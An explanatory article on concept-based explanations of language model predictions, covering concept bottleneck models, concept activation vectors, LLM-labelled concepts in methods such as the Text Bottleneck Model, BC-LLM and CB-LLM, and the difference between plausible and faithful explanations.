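# Concept-based explanations of language model predictions

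## What is a concept-based explanation of a language model's prediction?

A concept-based explanation describes a model's prediction in terms of intermediate variables that people can name. If a model labels a restaurant review "negative", the explanation might list slow service and high prices, whereas other methods would list influential words or internal numbers. Researchers developed the idea in its present form for image classifiers between 2017 and 2020 and have since applied it to text. The literature is young. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, the main family of these methods, and two of those papers date from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

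A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. An activation is the list it computes at one layer for one token or one input. The model uses the last activation to compute a score for every possible output, then converts the scores to probabilities. The prediction may be the next token, or a label such as "positive" if someone has trained or prompted the model to classify texts.

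A concept is a property of a text that a person can name and recognise, such as "complains about price". It can be a broad topic such as politics, a narrow one such as counting ranked-choice ballots, or a feature of style such as sarcasm. But someone who knows the field should be able to tell whether the concept is present in a given passage, according to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

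### Why word highlights and single neurons often fall short

Most explanation methods mark the parts of the input that contributed most to a prediction. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) object in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that this shows where the evidence is but not what it means. For example, if a method highlights "waited an hour" in the sentence "We waited an hour for a table and would do it again," the highlight is equally consistent with a model that treats the wait as a sign of bad service and one that treats it as a sign of a restaurant worth queuing for.

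An experiment on images shows that people may learn little from highlights. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a caption written into each picture. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the object or the caption. Fifty people studied highlighted pictures and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study covered only two highlighting methods, but the difficulty it found is not specific to images.

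Highlights on text also have technical problems. Some methods use gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change to the input, but readers usually want to know how the output would change if a whole phrase were removed. Other methods blank out words and observe how the output changes. Madsen and colleagues point out that the blanked text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, in which case the output reflects how the model handles strange input more than the role of the missing word.

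The smallest unit inside the model that an explanation could use is the neuron, a single number within an activation. The old objection to using neurons was that one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute such cases to superposition, in which a network represents very many concepts, each spread over a combination of neurons.

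Work from 2026 has weakened this objection considerably. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise found that short descriptions fit neurons well. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for the old image model.

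An interpretable neuron seldom explains why a model produced a particular output. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a complete explanation would be a long list. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that the neurons they picked out as detectors of harmful text usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who wants to know whether slow service counted against a restaurant also can't be sure that any one neuron represents slow service.

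### From text to concept values to prediction

The simplest concept-based scheme puts the variables of interest into the calculation itself. A concept encoder g turns a text x into a list of concept values c, one number for each concept, saying how far that concept is present. A head f then turns the concept values into the prediction y:

x → c → y, where c = g(x) and y = f(c)

The head is usually linear. It multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias:

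score = bias + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

For a choice between two labels, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability.

Suppose a review praises the cooking but complains about a forty-minute wait. The encoder scores two concepts, food and service, from −1 for strong criticism to +1 for strong praise.

| Term | Concept value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
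| Food | +0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Service | −0.8 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Bias | | | −0.2 |
| Total | | | +0.4 |

A score of 0.4 gives a probability of about 0.60 that the review is positive. The explanation is how much each concept contributed to the score. Good food raised it by 1.8 and bad service lowered it by 1.2. A user can also change a concept's value and recompute the prediction. Setting service to 0 raises the score to 1.6 and the probability to about 0.83.

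The contributions add up exactly in the score but not in the probability. Removing the complaint from this review raises the score by 1.2 and the probability by 23 percentage points. In a review with a score of 4, the same increase in score would raise the probability by only about one point, from 0.98 to 0.99. The 23-point effect of the service complaint therefore applies only to this review.

The edit also changes only a number inside the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with a medical example. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, and a model can still use swelling to predict arthritis. Changing the swelling value then shows how the model's prediction depends on that value, not how treating the swelling would affect the patient. Similarly, setting service to 0 differs from rewriting the review without the complaint, because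 the encoder has to process the rewritten text again, which may also change the food value.

The scheme has two limits. First, the explanation stops at the concept values. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, call the approach explainable because its last step is a simple linear classifier, but they acknowledge that the step from input to concepts is not explainable. The table doesn't show why service received a value of −0.8. Second, the concepts must capture everything in the text that matters for the label. If many reviewers care about price and the encoder has no price concept, then, as Knab and colleagues explain, the model either loses that information and predicts less well or encodes it in the values of other concepts, a problem known as leakage.

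### Two origins

Two lines of work on images supplied the methods that researchers now use on language models. In the first, Kim and colleagues tested whether a concept chosen by the user mattered to a trained network's predictions. They represented the concept as a direction in the space of activations, called a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side.

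The next step is to measure how the score for a class, say "zebra", changes when the activation moves slightly in that direction. If h is the function that computes the zebra score from the activation a, the sensitivity is

S = ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) is the gradient of the score. A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that picture. Kim and colleagues then report the share of all zebra pictures with a positive S. This share ignores the size of the effect, so a concept with a slight influence on every picture can outrank one with a large influence on half of them.

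Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its share differed reliably from one half. In the experiment with captioned pictures, the method tracked far more accurately than highlights what the networks had relied on. They also applied it to a network that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. A type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease strongly influenced the "mild" grade, which was consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

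For text, the examples are sentences. Yang and colleagues mention an early application to sentiment classification that used "positive adjectives" as the concept. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a language model helps write texts with and without a given concept, and the resulting collection can be used to find that concept in any other language model.

Koh and colleagues instead built the concepts into the network before training. Their concept bottleneck model follows the x → c → y scheme, using human labels for the concepts. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty for differences between each unit's output and the human label. The network computes its prediction only from the output of this layer, the concept bottleneck. They tested the design on about 36,000 knee x-rays, for which radiologists had graded ten concepts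 such as bone spurs, and on nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the human labels, and the head learns separately from the human labels themselves.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's output, mistakes included.
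- In joint training, both learn together, and a number λ sets how much concept errors count beside errors in the final prediction.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and about 24% for the two other training methods. Koh and colleagues then simulated a radiologist who corrects the model's concept values. Correcting two of the ten values reduced the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

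In these experiments, when λ was very small, training gave far more weight to the final prediction than to the concepts. Replacing the model's x-ray concept values with the correct ones then slightly increased the error. The units still had names like "bone spurs", but the head had learned to use them for something those names didn't describe.

### Built in or added afterwards

Poeta and colleagues divide the field into models built around concepts and explanations made after training. Explanations made after training work on a model that is already in use, without retraining it, and they let the user ask about a concept that nobody had in mind when the model was trained. A model built around concepts has a fixed list of them, and Koh and colleagues needed human labels for every concept on their list. They considered leaving the list incomplete and adding a side channel, which is any path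 to the output that bypasses the listed concepts. But the side channel may carry the same information as a listed concept, so editing that concept's value would no longer isolate its effect.

The case against explanations made after training is that ordinary training does nothing to ensure that the model represents the concepts in a usable form. When Koh and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict their bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations, it got 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Madsen and colleagues add that a classifier can find a concept such as "mentions a waiter" in the activations even if the prediction never depends on it. *From Found to Designed* (2026) cites comparisons in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits activations into thousands of separate features, recovered only a fraction of the same features when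 retrained from a different random start.

Madsen and colleagues have a stake in this, since their company, Guide Labs, builds concepts into Steerling-8B, a model that writes text. But a classifier can detect concepts in a model that the model doesn't use, so an explanation made after training needs a separate test of whether its concepts affect the output.

### Encoders and explainers

A large language model can serve as a concept encoder or a concept explainer. As an encoder, the model or part of it replaces g, taking the review as input and returning +0.9 for food and −0.8 for service. As an explainer, it describes in words the concepts behind a prediction or an activation. Feldhus and Kopf describe the common procedure for explaining a neuron, in which a researcher collects the text fragments that activate it most and asks a language model what they have in common. The model returns a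 phrase such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

A newer kind of explainer works directly from the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in writing and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the description omits too much, the second copy can't rebuild the activation. The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on.

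If an encoder assigns the wrong value to the service, that value goes into the sum and shifts the prediction, so the explanation at least includes the error. An explainer's sentence, however, is usually not part of the calculation, so it can be entirely wrong without changing the prediction.

### Plausibility and two kinds of faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the model. Feldhus and Kopf note that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. For example, "The food outweighed the slow service" would sound like a sensible explanation of a prediction about a mixed review even if the prediction depended only on the review's exclamation marks.

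Madsen and colleagues split faithfulness into two parts, one of which is causal faithfulness. An explanation has causal faithfulness if it correctly predicts how the output changes when someone changes the cited variable. They require that the variable takes part in computing the output, that the predicted change matches the observed change within a stated tolerance, and that the edit stays within the range of values the model was trained to handle. The restaurant example meets these conditions. According to the table, setting service to 0 will add 1.2 to the score, and since the head only adds, the score rises by exactly 1.2. The same arithmetic would apply to setting service to −40, but the encoder could not produce that value from any review.

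Semantic faithfulness requires a concept's name to describe correctly and fully what its variable encodes. Madsen and colleagues also require that the named concepts together account for a stated share of the prediction and that the remainder be reported. If a side channel added 3.0 to the restaurant review's score, the figures for food and service would still be right, but they would explain the smaller part of the result.

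Their example of the difference is a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. Suppose a model uses it to sort short biographies by occupation. Setting the variable to zero changes the output by exactly the amount the explanation predicts, so the explanation is causally faithful. But a reader will conclude that the person's interest in sport made the difference, when some or all of it may have come from the person's gender. Further edits to the variable can't reveal this mistake, because they only test how the variable affects the output, not whether its name is accurate. To find the mistake, one has to change the text and check whether the value of "sports" differs between two biographies that are identical except for the person's gender.

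## How can a prompted LLM supply the concept values for a simple predictor?

Koh and colleagues needed people to label every concept in their training data. A prompted large language model (LLM) can label the concepts instead. Someone writes one question per concept, such as "What does the review say about the service?", with a fixed set of possible answers. The LLM answers every question about every text, a program converts the answers to numbers, and a small head learns to predict the label from those numbers. The LLM serves as the concept encoder and needs no training for that role.

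### Finding concepts from mistakes

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) also leaves the choice of concepts to the LLM, GPT-4. Its Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and tries to add one in each of 30 rounds. Each concept has a name, a description, a question, the permitted answers, a guide to when each answer applies, and a number for each answer. For "build quality" in product reviews, "positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0. The head therefore can't distinguish a review that both praises and criticises the build from one that never mentions it.

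Each round goes as follows:

1. The program looks for training texts that have similar concept values but that the current head predicts badly.
2. It puts up to 20 of them in a prompt, with their labels and the list of existing concepts, and GPT-4 proposes a new concept that would help tell them apart.
3. A second prompt repairs faults in the proposal, such as an ambiguous question.
4. GPT-4 scores the training texts on the new concept, and a new head learns from the enlarged set of values.
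5. The concept stays only if the new head beats the old one by a set margin on a random sample of 100 training texts.

Suppose the model has only two concepts, atmosphere and food quality. A three-star review that praises both but complains about the short menu gets the values +1 and +1, and so does a five-star review that praises everything. No predictor can separate the two reviews, because its input is the same for both. Adding "menu variety" as a third concept gives the two reviews different values, so a predictor can separate them.

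To score a text, GPT-4 copies out the relevant passages, reasons about them and then picks an answer. It gets no examples of correctly scored texts. The predictor is a linear regression when the label is a number, such as a star rating or a hate speech score, and a logistic regression when the label is a category. Its weights show how much each concept matters across the dataset, while the concept values and copied passages show how the concepts apply to one text.

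Ludan and colleagues tested the model on 12 datasets, mostly with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. They compared it with GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on the task and with GPT-4 prompted directly for the label, given up to ten labelled examples. The first nine rows of the table give the percentage of correct labels, and the last three give the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 asked directly | GPT-3.5 with further training |
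|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Product reviews | 97.2% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Sentiment of poems | 80.0% | 62.8% | 82.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Patent categories | 46.4% | 47.4% | 60.4% |
| Purpose of a citation | 72.4% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| Fake news | 75.5% | 84.2% | 95.0% |
| Partisan news | 80.4% | 80.8% | 85.2% |
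| Restaurant stars | 0.367 | 0.272 | 0.300 |
| Yelp stars | 0.467 | 0.412 | 0.400 |
| Hate speech score | 1.179 | 1.666 | 1.079 |

The bottleneck reduces performance only slightly when the label is roughly a sum of separate judgements, as in most reviews, but much more on fake news detection. Ludan and colleagues suggest that the concepts in that task depend on one another, since whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum can't represent that dependence.

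The concept values were also worse on fake news. Ludan and colleagues had students answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. For the median concept, GPT-4 agreed with the students 89% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 55% of the time on fake news. GPT-4 scored one of the fake-news concepts, "fact checking", without being able to look anything up.

Some of the good results owe less to the method than they seem to, because some concepts amount to asking the LLM for the label. Three of the researchers inspected the concepts for six datasets and judged that 15% were of this kind. In five repeated runs on restaurant reviews, the error ranged from 0.29 to 0.48, and the two best runs both included such concepts, for example "overall restaurant quality". That concept explains almost nothing about why a review received four stars.

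### Swapping concepts in and out

The Text Bottleneck Model never drops a concept it has accepted, and each proposal draws on only about 20 texts. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, which avoids both limits. It fixes the number of concepts at K, often about five, and repeatedly tries to replace one of them with a better one.

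BC-LLM is a Bayesian method. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each set of concepts before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it. A statistician can write down a prior when choosing among 50 measured variables, but nobody can do so for every question one might ask about a text. BC-LLM therefore treats the LLM's proposals as if they came from a prior. This assumes that, for a medical task, an LLM is more likely to suggest "history of kidney disease" than something irrelevant. The same LLM then scores the texts on the concepts it proposed.

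Before the search, the LLM lists short key phrases for every text, such as "chronic kidney disease". Each step of the search then removes one concept and randomly splits the data into two halves, A and B. A simple statistical model finds the key phrases in A that improve prediction of the label beyond what the remaining concepts achieve. Given the most useful phrases, the LLM proposes about ten candidate concepts, phrased as yes/no questions, and answers all of them for every text. It normally answers 1 or 0 but may give a probability if unsure.

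Half B decides whether a candidate replaces the removed concept. In the simplest version, with one candidate, the probability of accepting it is

α = min(1, p(labels in B | labels in A, new set) / p(labels in B | labels in A, old set))

The search always accepts the new set of concepts if the labels in B are twice as probable under it as under the old set, and accepts it half the time if they are half as probable. Sometimes accepting a worse set lets the search leave a set that no single replacement would improve.

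Showing the LLM only some of the labels is a compromise. If it saw none of them, most of its proposals would be irrelevant and the search would be slow. If it saw all of them and the method treated its proposals as already updated on the data, the acceptance probability would always be 1, so the method would accept even bad proposals.

BC-LLM keeps about 20 of the concept sets it visits and averages their predictions. The share of these sets that contain a concept indicates the level of confidence that the concept matters. In a study of heart failure patients, for example, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sets and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%. But averaging makes a single prediction harder to explain, because each set has its own table of contributions.

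### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove that BC-LLM finds the right concepts if it has enough data, even when the LLM's prior is poor or inconsistent. They measure the quality of a set of concepts c by

L(c) = max over θ of E[log p(Y | X, θ, c)]

where θ stands for the weights of the head, X for a text and Y for its label. L(c) is thus how well the best possible head could predict new labels from those concepts. The right set, C*, is the one with the highest L. The theorem concerns a search that runs for a very long time. As the number of training texts grows, the share of time that the search spends at C* approaches 1, wherever it started.

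The proof assumes that the texts are independent draws from one source, that C* beats every other set by a fixed margin, and that no concept in a set is redundant given the others. It also assumes a limit on how fast the number of possible proposals can grow with the data.

The most demanding assumption is that, whichever K − 1 concepts are in place, one of the missing members of C* is the best single addition and the LLM proposes it with at least some fixed probability. The LLM can make many bad proposals, because the search uses half B to reject them. But if the LLM never proposes an important concept, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem may also fail to apply when two concepts are useful only together, since the search replaces one concept at a time.

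The theorem does not guarantee that the concept values are correct. Its proof defines a concept as whatever function the LLM computes when it answers the question. If the LLM counts everyone who has ever smoked as a current smoker, the head receives values for "has ever smoked" under the name "currently smokes", and the search will keep the concept if it predicts well. BC-LLM can therefore find the most predictive set of concepts and still give some of them misleading names.

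*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how uncertain each LLM-supplied concept label is, with guarantees that hold for any data distribution. Its training procedure then accounts for the differences in reliability between labels.

In the first of two tests of BC-LLM on text, Feng and colleagues took real clinical notes and simulated an outcome from five facts about each patient, such as smoking and unemployment. Trained on 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that was given the true concepts from the start. The test favoured BC-LLM because the simulated outcome followed the same kind of formula as the head.

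The second test used real outcomes. A hospital already had a model that used laboratory values and other records to predict whether heart failure patients would be readmitted. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning that 60% of the time it ranked a patient who was later readmitted above one who wasn't. Adding four concepts that BC-LLM chose from the discharge notes raised the AUC to 0.64, while two other ways of choosing concepts with an LLM gave 0.59. But the test had only 500 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for BC-LLM's AUC ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain.

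An experiment on photographs of birds gave similar results. BC-LLM identified 68.0% of the species correctly, compared with 65.8% for a model with human-labelled concepts and 66.4% for an ordinary image network, and the confidence intervals again overlapped. BC-LLM did about as well as the model with human-labelled concepts even though the LLM had to find the concepts without being told that the labels were bird species.

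### Adjectives as concepts

Hate speech is harder to divide into concepts than a restaurant review, which divides readily into food, service and price, because so much of hate speech depends on tone and context. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) used adjectives such as "insulting", "sexist" and "conciliatory" as the concepts, from a list that social scientists helped compile. The model's task was to recognise hate speech, trolling and counter speech (responses to hate).

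The researchers asked Llama 3.1, a small open model, whether each adjective described the text. They used the probability that the answer would begin with "yes" as the concept value, because an LLM's written answer can vary from one run to the next, while this probability is always the same for a given prompt. They chose an open model because the method needs access to these probabilities.

The head is more complicated than a weighted sum. If v is the list of concept values, the head first computes

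z = sigmoid(Wv) ⊙ v

where W is a table of learned weights, the sigmoid function turns each entry of Wv into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means that these numbers multiply the concept values one by one. How much of "insulting" gets through can thus depend on the values of all the other adjectives. A small neural network then computes the prediction from z.

The explanation for a text lists the adjectives with the highest values in z. These values show how strongly each adjective enters the final network, but not whether it counts for or against the predicted label. A linear head would have shown both, with little loss in performance. The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights every label equally. Their model averaged 0.685 on five datasets, while logistic regression on the same concept values averaged 0.670. The best conventional classifier, XLM-RoBERTa-large,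 averaged 0.713.

The lists of adjectives also need cautious reading. In one example, the explanation for a hateful comment included "sexist" and "gender discriminatory", which described the post that the comment was answering. When the researchers shuffled the values of one adjective at a time across the test texts, performance usually changed by less than half a point, although shuffling "insulting" lowered it by 3.7 points on a set of German posts. Many adjectives evidently carry overlapping information, so an adjective can appear in an explanation even though the model would do about as well without it. In a small survey, 15 colleagues rated 42% of the cited adjectives relevant and 28% irrelevant, but such ratings measure only how plausible the explanations seem.

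Experts may not be needed to write the list of adjectives. GPT-4o produced 321 adjectives that covered about 24% of the experts' list. With these adjectives, the model scored 0.778 on the German posts and 0.720 on YouTube comments, compared with 0.781 and 0.739 with the experts' list.

### The cost of asking

If every concept needs its own query, the cost is the number of texts times the number of concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as the reason why the Text Bottleneck Model used only 250 texts from each dataset. For a collection of 560,000 texts and a list of 476 concepts, the number of queries is

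560,000 × 476 = 266,560,000

or about 267 million. At one query per second, they would take more than eight years. New texts also need a full set of answers before the head can make a prediction.

One remedy is to put several questions in the same prompt. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) describes prompts with up to 20 questions. Using 20 per prompt would reduce the 476 queries per text to 24 and the total to about 13 million. *ClinStructor* (2025) criticises the Text Bottleneck Model's repeated rounds as too expensive and instead extracts all relevant features of a clinical text in a single step.

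Feng and colleagues argue that BC-LLM is efficient because it scores only the concepts that come up in the search. With five concepts and five rounds, it makes 25 scoring queries per text, compared with 476 for the long list. But much of this reduction comes from grouping the questions. Each BC-LLM query contains about ten questions, so the LLM answers about 250 per text, and grouping the 476 questions in tens would reduce them to 48 queries.

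Training a smaller model to imitate the LLM's answers reduces computation even more. Researchers have developed this approach for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that a computer can compare or search them. People can't interpret the numbers in an ordinary embedding, but *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) presents an embedding in which each number is an LLM's yes/no answer to a question about the text. Computing this embedding takes one LLM call per question, but a single model trained on the LLM's answers can produce all the answers at once.

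*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM answers for only 100 texts per question, so 476 questions would take 47,600 answers, however large the collection. A small regression model then predicts the answer for any other text from an ordinary embedding. The drawback is that the concept value for those texts is an estimate of the LLM's answer, computed from embedding values that nobody can interpret.

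Oda and colleagues sorted 6.8 million texts into groups and subgroups, then had an LLM write questions that distinguish each group from the others. This produced four levels, from 213 general questions to 13,914 specific ones. More questions made the embeddings better at tasks such as search but gave people more to read. Going from the third level, with 3,462 questions, to the fourth improved performance only slightly and added a lot of reading.

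One method shortens what the reader has to read by replacing specific questions with a more general one that follows from them. For example, the reader might see "Does the article concern insects?" where the embedding contains an answer about a genus or species of flies. The embedding doesn't change, so performance stays the same. But the reader no longer sees the exact distinction that the predictor used, and the general question may not always follow from the specific ones, because another language model matched them.

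*Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a method for tasks with few labelled examples. It predicts the label from the similarity between the text and each concept, so there is no head to train.

### Whose prediction is explained?

All these explanations are about the new pipeline, not the answer the LLM would have given if asked for the label. When GPT-4 answers "Is this story fake?", it doesn't use the weights of a head fitted to its answers to other questions.

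An LLM's direct answer can often differ from the prediction of a pipeline that uses the LLM as its encoder. Ludan and colleagues found that GPT-4 labelled 62.8% of the poems correctly when asked directly, while the pipeline with GPT-4 as its encoder labelled 80.0% correctly, so the two must have disagreed on at least 17% of the poems. On fake news, the direct answers were better by almost nine percentage points. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 had an average macro-F1 of 0.42 when asked directly and 0.685 when it supplied values for the adjectives. Part of that gain comes from the labelled examples that trained the head, which Llama 3.1 did not have when it answered directly.

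Someone who wants these explanations must therefore use the pipeline's predictions, even where the LLM's own answers would have been better. The LLM's scoring also remains opaque even though the head is transparent. The passages that GPT-4 copies out can help a person check a concept value, but they are part of the model's own account of its scoring and may leave out what determined the score. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues state that their method does not make the LLM itself transparent.

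In one experiment, they added a definition of each adjective to the prompt and scored the texts again. The correlation between the old and new concept values was only about 0.6. Macro-F1 fell from 0.739 to 0.702 on the YouTube comments but hardly changed on the German posts, going from 0.781 to 0.778. Two quite different sets of values for the same adjectives therefore predicted the German labels about equally well, so macro-F1 could not be used to tell which set fitted the adjectives better.

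## How is a concept layer built into a text classifier?

An ordinary text classifier can be trained to compute the concept values itself, with the LLM used only to prepare the training data. This costs less than querying an LLM about every new text. The classifier is usually a pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa, small language models that turn a text into an activation of several hundred numbers. Normally a head predicts the label directly from that activation, but this design puts a concept layer between the activation and the head.

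### An extra layer in BERT

Koh and colleagues had resized an existing layer to form their bottleneck. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, expected this to damage a language model, whose activation has far more numbers than a task has concepts. They left the activation z as it was and added a small layer after it:

x → z → c → y

The design was tested with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older type of network. Joint training gave the best results for both concepts and labels.

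The C3M method starts with a few concepts that people have labelled. For restaurant reviews, these were food, ambiance, service and noise, each marked as positive, negative or unknown. The researchers gave ChatGPT this list and used it to generate more concepts. They dropped the ones that hardly any reviews mentioned, such as parking and Wi-Fi, and kept six, including price and waiting time. They then used ChatGPT to label all ten concepts in more reviews.

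Many of these labels were wrong. Compared with human labels, ChatGPT was right about service 78.7% of the time, about ambiance 69.2% and, in film reviews, about emotional arousal only 60.5%. C3M softens the effect of such errors by training on blends of two reviews, a technique called MixUp. For each blend it draws a random λ between 0.5 and 1 and mixes the activations, concept labels and final labels in the same proportion:

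z = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂

c = λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Suppose λ is 0.8, the first review has a human label of "positive" for service, and the second has a ChatGPT label of "negative". The concept layer is trained to predict 80% positive and 20% negative for the blend. If ChatGPT was wrong, the wrong label makes up only a fifth of the target. The second review has the larger share in other blends, but a wrong label rarely makes up the whole target, so the layer is less likely to memorise it.

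The BERT version got 93.7% of the restaurant concepts right with human labels alone. With ChatGPT's labels added, it got 89.6% right without blending and 94.4% with blending. These last two figures include six concepts that only ChatGPT had labelled, so they partly measure agreement with ChatGPT. The blended version predicted the star rating correctly 70.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary BERT.

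The much larger gain on the film reviews came from having more training reviews. Tan and colleagues started with 100 reviews and added 1,000 that ChatGPT had labelled for concepts, which raised accuracy on the final label from 77.4% to 98.2%. An ordinary BERT trained on the same extra reviews without any concepts improved by a similar amount, from 80.5% to 98.9%.

### CB-LLM in five steps

C3M still needs some human labels, and an LLM has to answer a question for every pairing of a text with a concept. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* presents CB-LLM, which needs neither. Its version for classification works as follows:

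1. ChatGPT lists features that are typical of each class, such as "rude staff" for negative Yelp reviews. This takes one prompt per class, and each concept belongs to the class whose prompt produced it. The four test datasets have between 208 and 476 concepts.
2. A sentence-embedding model E turns every concept name and every training text into a list of numbers. The score of concept j for text x is the product of the two lists, Sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x), which is high when the name and the text have similar meanings.
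3. A correction step changes the scores. The corrected score S′ⱼ(x) equals Sⱼ(x) if that score is above zero and concept j belongs to the true class of the text. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The language model and the concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores. If A(x) is the layer's output, training maximises the average of Sim(A(x), S′(x)) over the training texts. Sim is a form of cosine similarity that cubes the values first, so that the largest ones count most.
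5. A linear head learns to predict the class from A⁺(x), which is A(x) with all negative values set to 0. The developers drop negative values because one could mean either that the concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

The head's weights W and bias b minimise

average of CE(WA⁺(x) + b, y) + λ(α‖W‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖W‖₂²)

The cross-entropy, CE, is large when the head assigns the true class a low probability. The second part of the loss penalises large weights. With α at 0.99, nearly all of the penalty comes from ‖W‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. This pushes many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. The explanation of a prediction lists the concepts with the largest products of weight and concept value.

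The method is fast because step 2 replaces the LLM's answers with simple multiplication. Scoring a dataset of 560,000 texts took less than two hours, while Llama 3 needed almost nine hours to label 1,000 texts. With RoBERTa as the language model, the accuracy was:

| Dataset | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | Ordinary RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2), positive or negative | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
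| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News, four topics | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia, 14 types of encyclopedia entry | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Without the correction step, the concept layer costs up to five percentage points. With it, the loss almost disappears.

### Training on the answer

The correction step uses the true label to determine what the concept values should be. Suppose a review praises a restaurant's food but complains about the bill. The table shows invented similarity scores for three concepts and the training targets derived from them.

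| Concept | Class | Similarity | Target if the review is positive | Target if the review is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavours | Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Quiet atmosphere | Positive | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Given the same review text, the layer learns to label the meal as not overpriced if the reviewer's overall rating was good, and the flavours as not amazing if it was bad.

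CB-LLM doesn't use the label when it classifies a new text, so its test accuracy is valid. But its training targets depend on the class, because only concepts from the true class can be above zero. To reproduce them, the layer has to determine whether a review is positive or negative and activate concepts from that class. The value of "overpriced" then means something like "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". For a mixed review, a layer that reproduced the targets perfectly would leave out all the evidence for the other class, which is often what a reader most wants to see.

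Some correction of the concept scores is reasonable because sentence embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. A review that praises low prices may therefore score high on "overpriced". Using the true label to correct the scores removes many such errors, and it does little harm when the classes share few concepts, as with DBpedia's plants and ships. It does the most harm in sentiment classification, where a single text often contains evidence for both classes.

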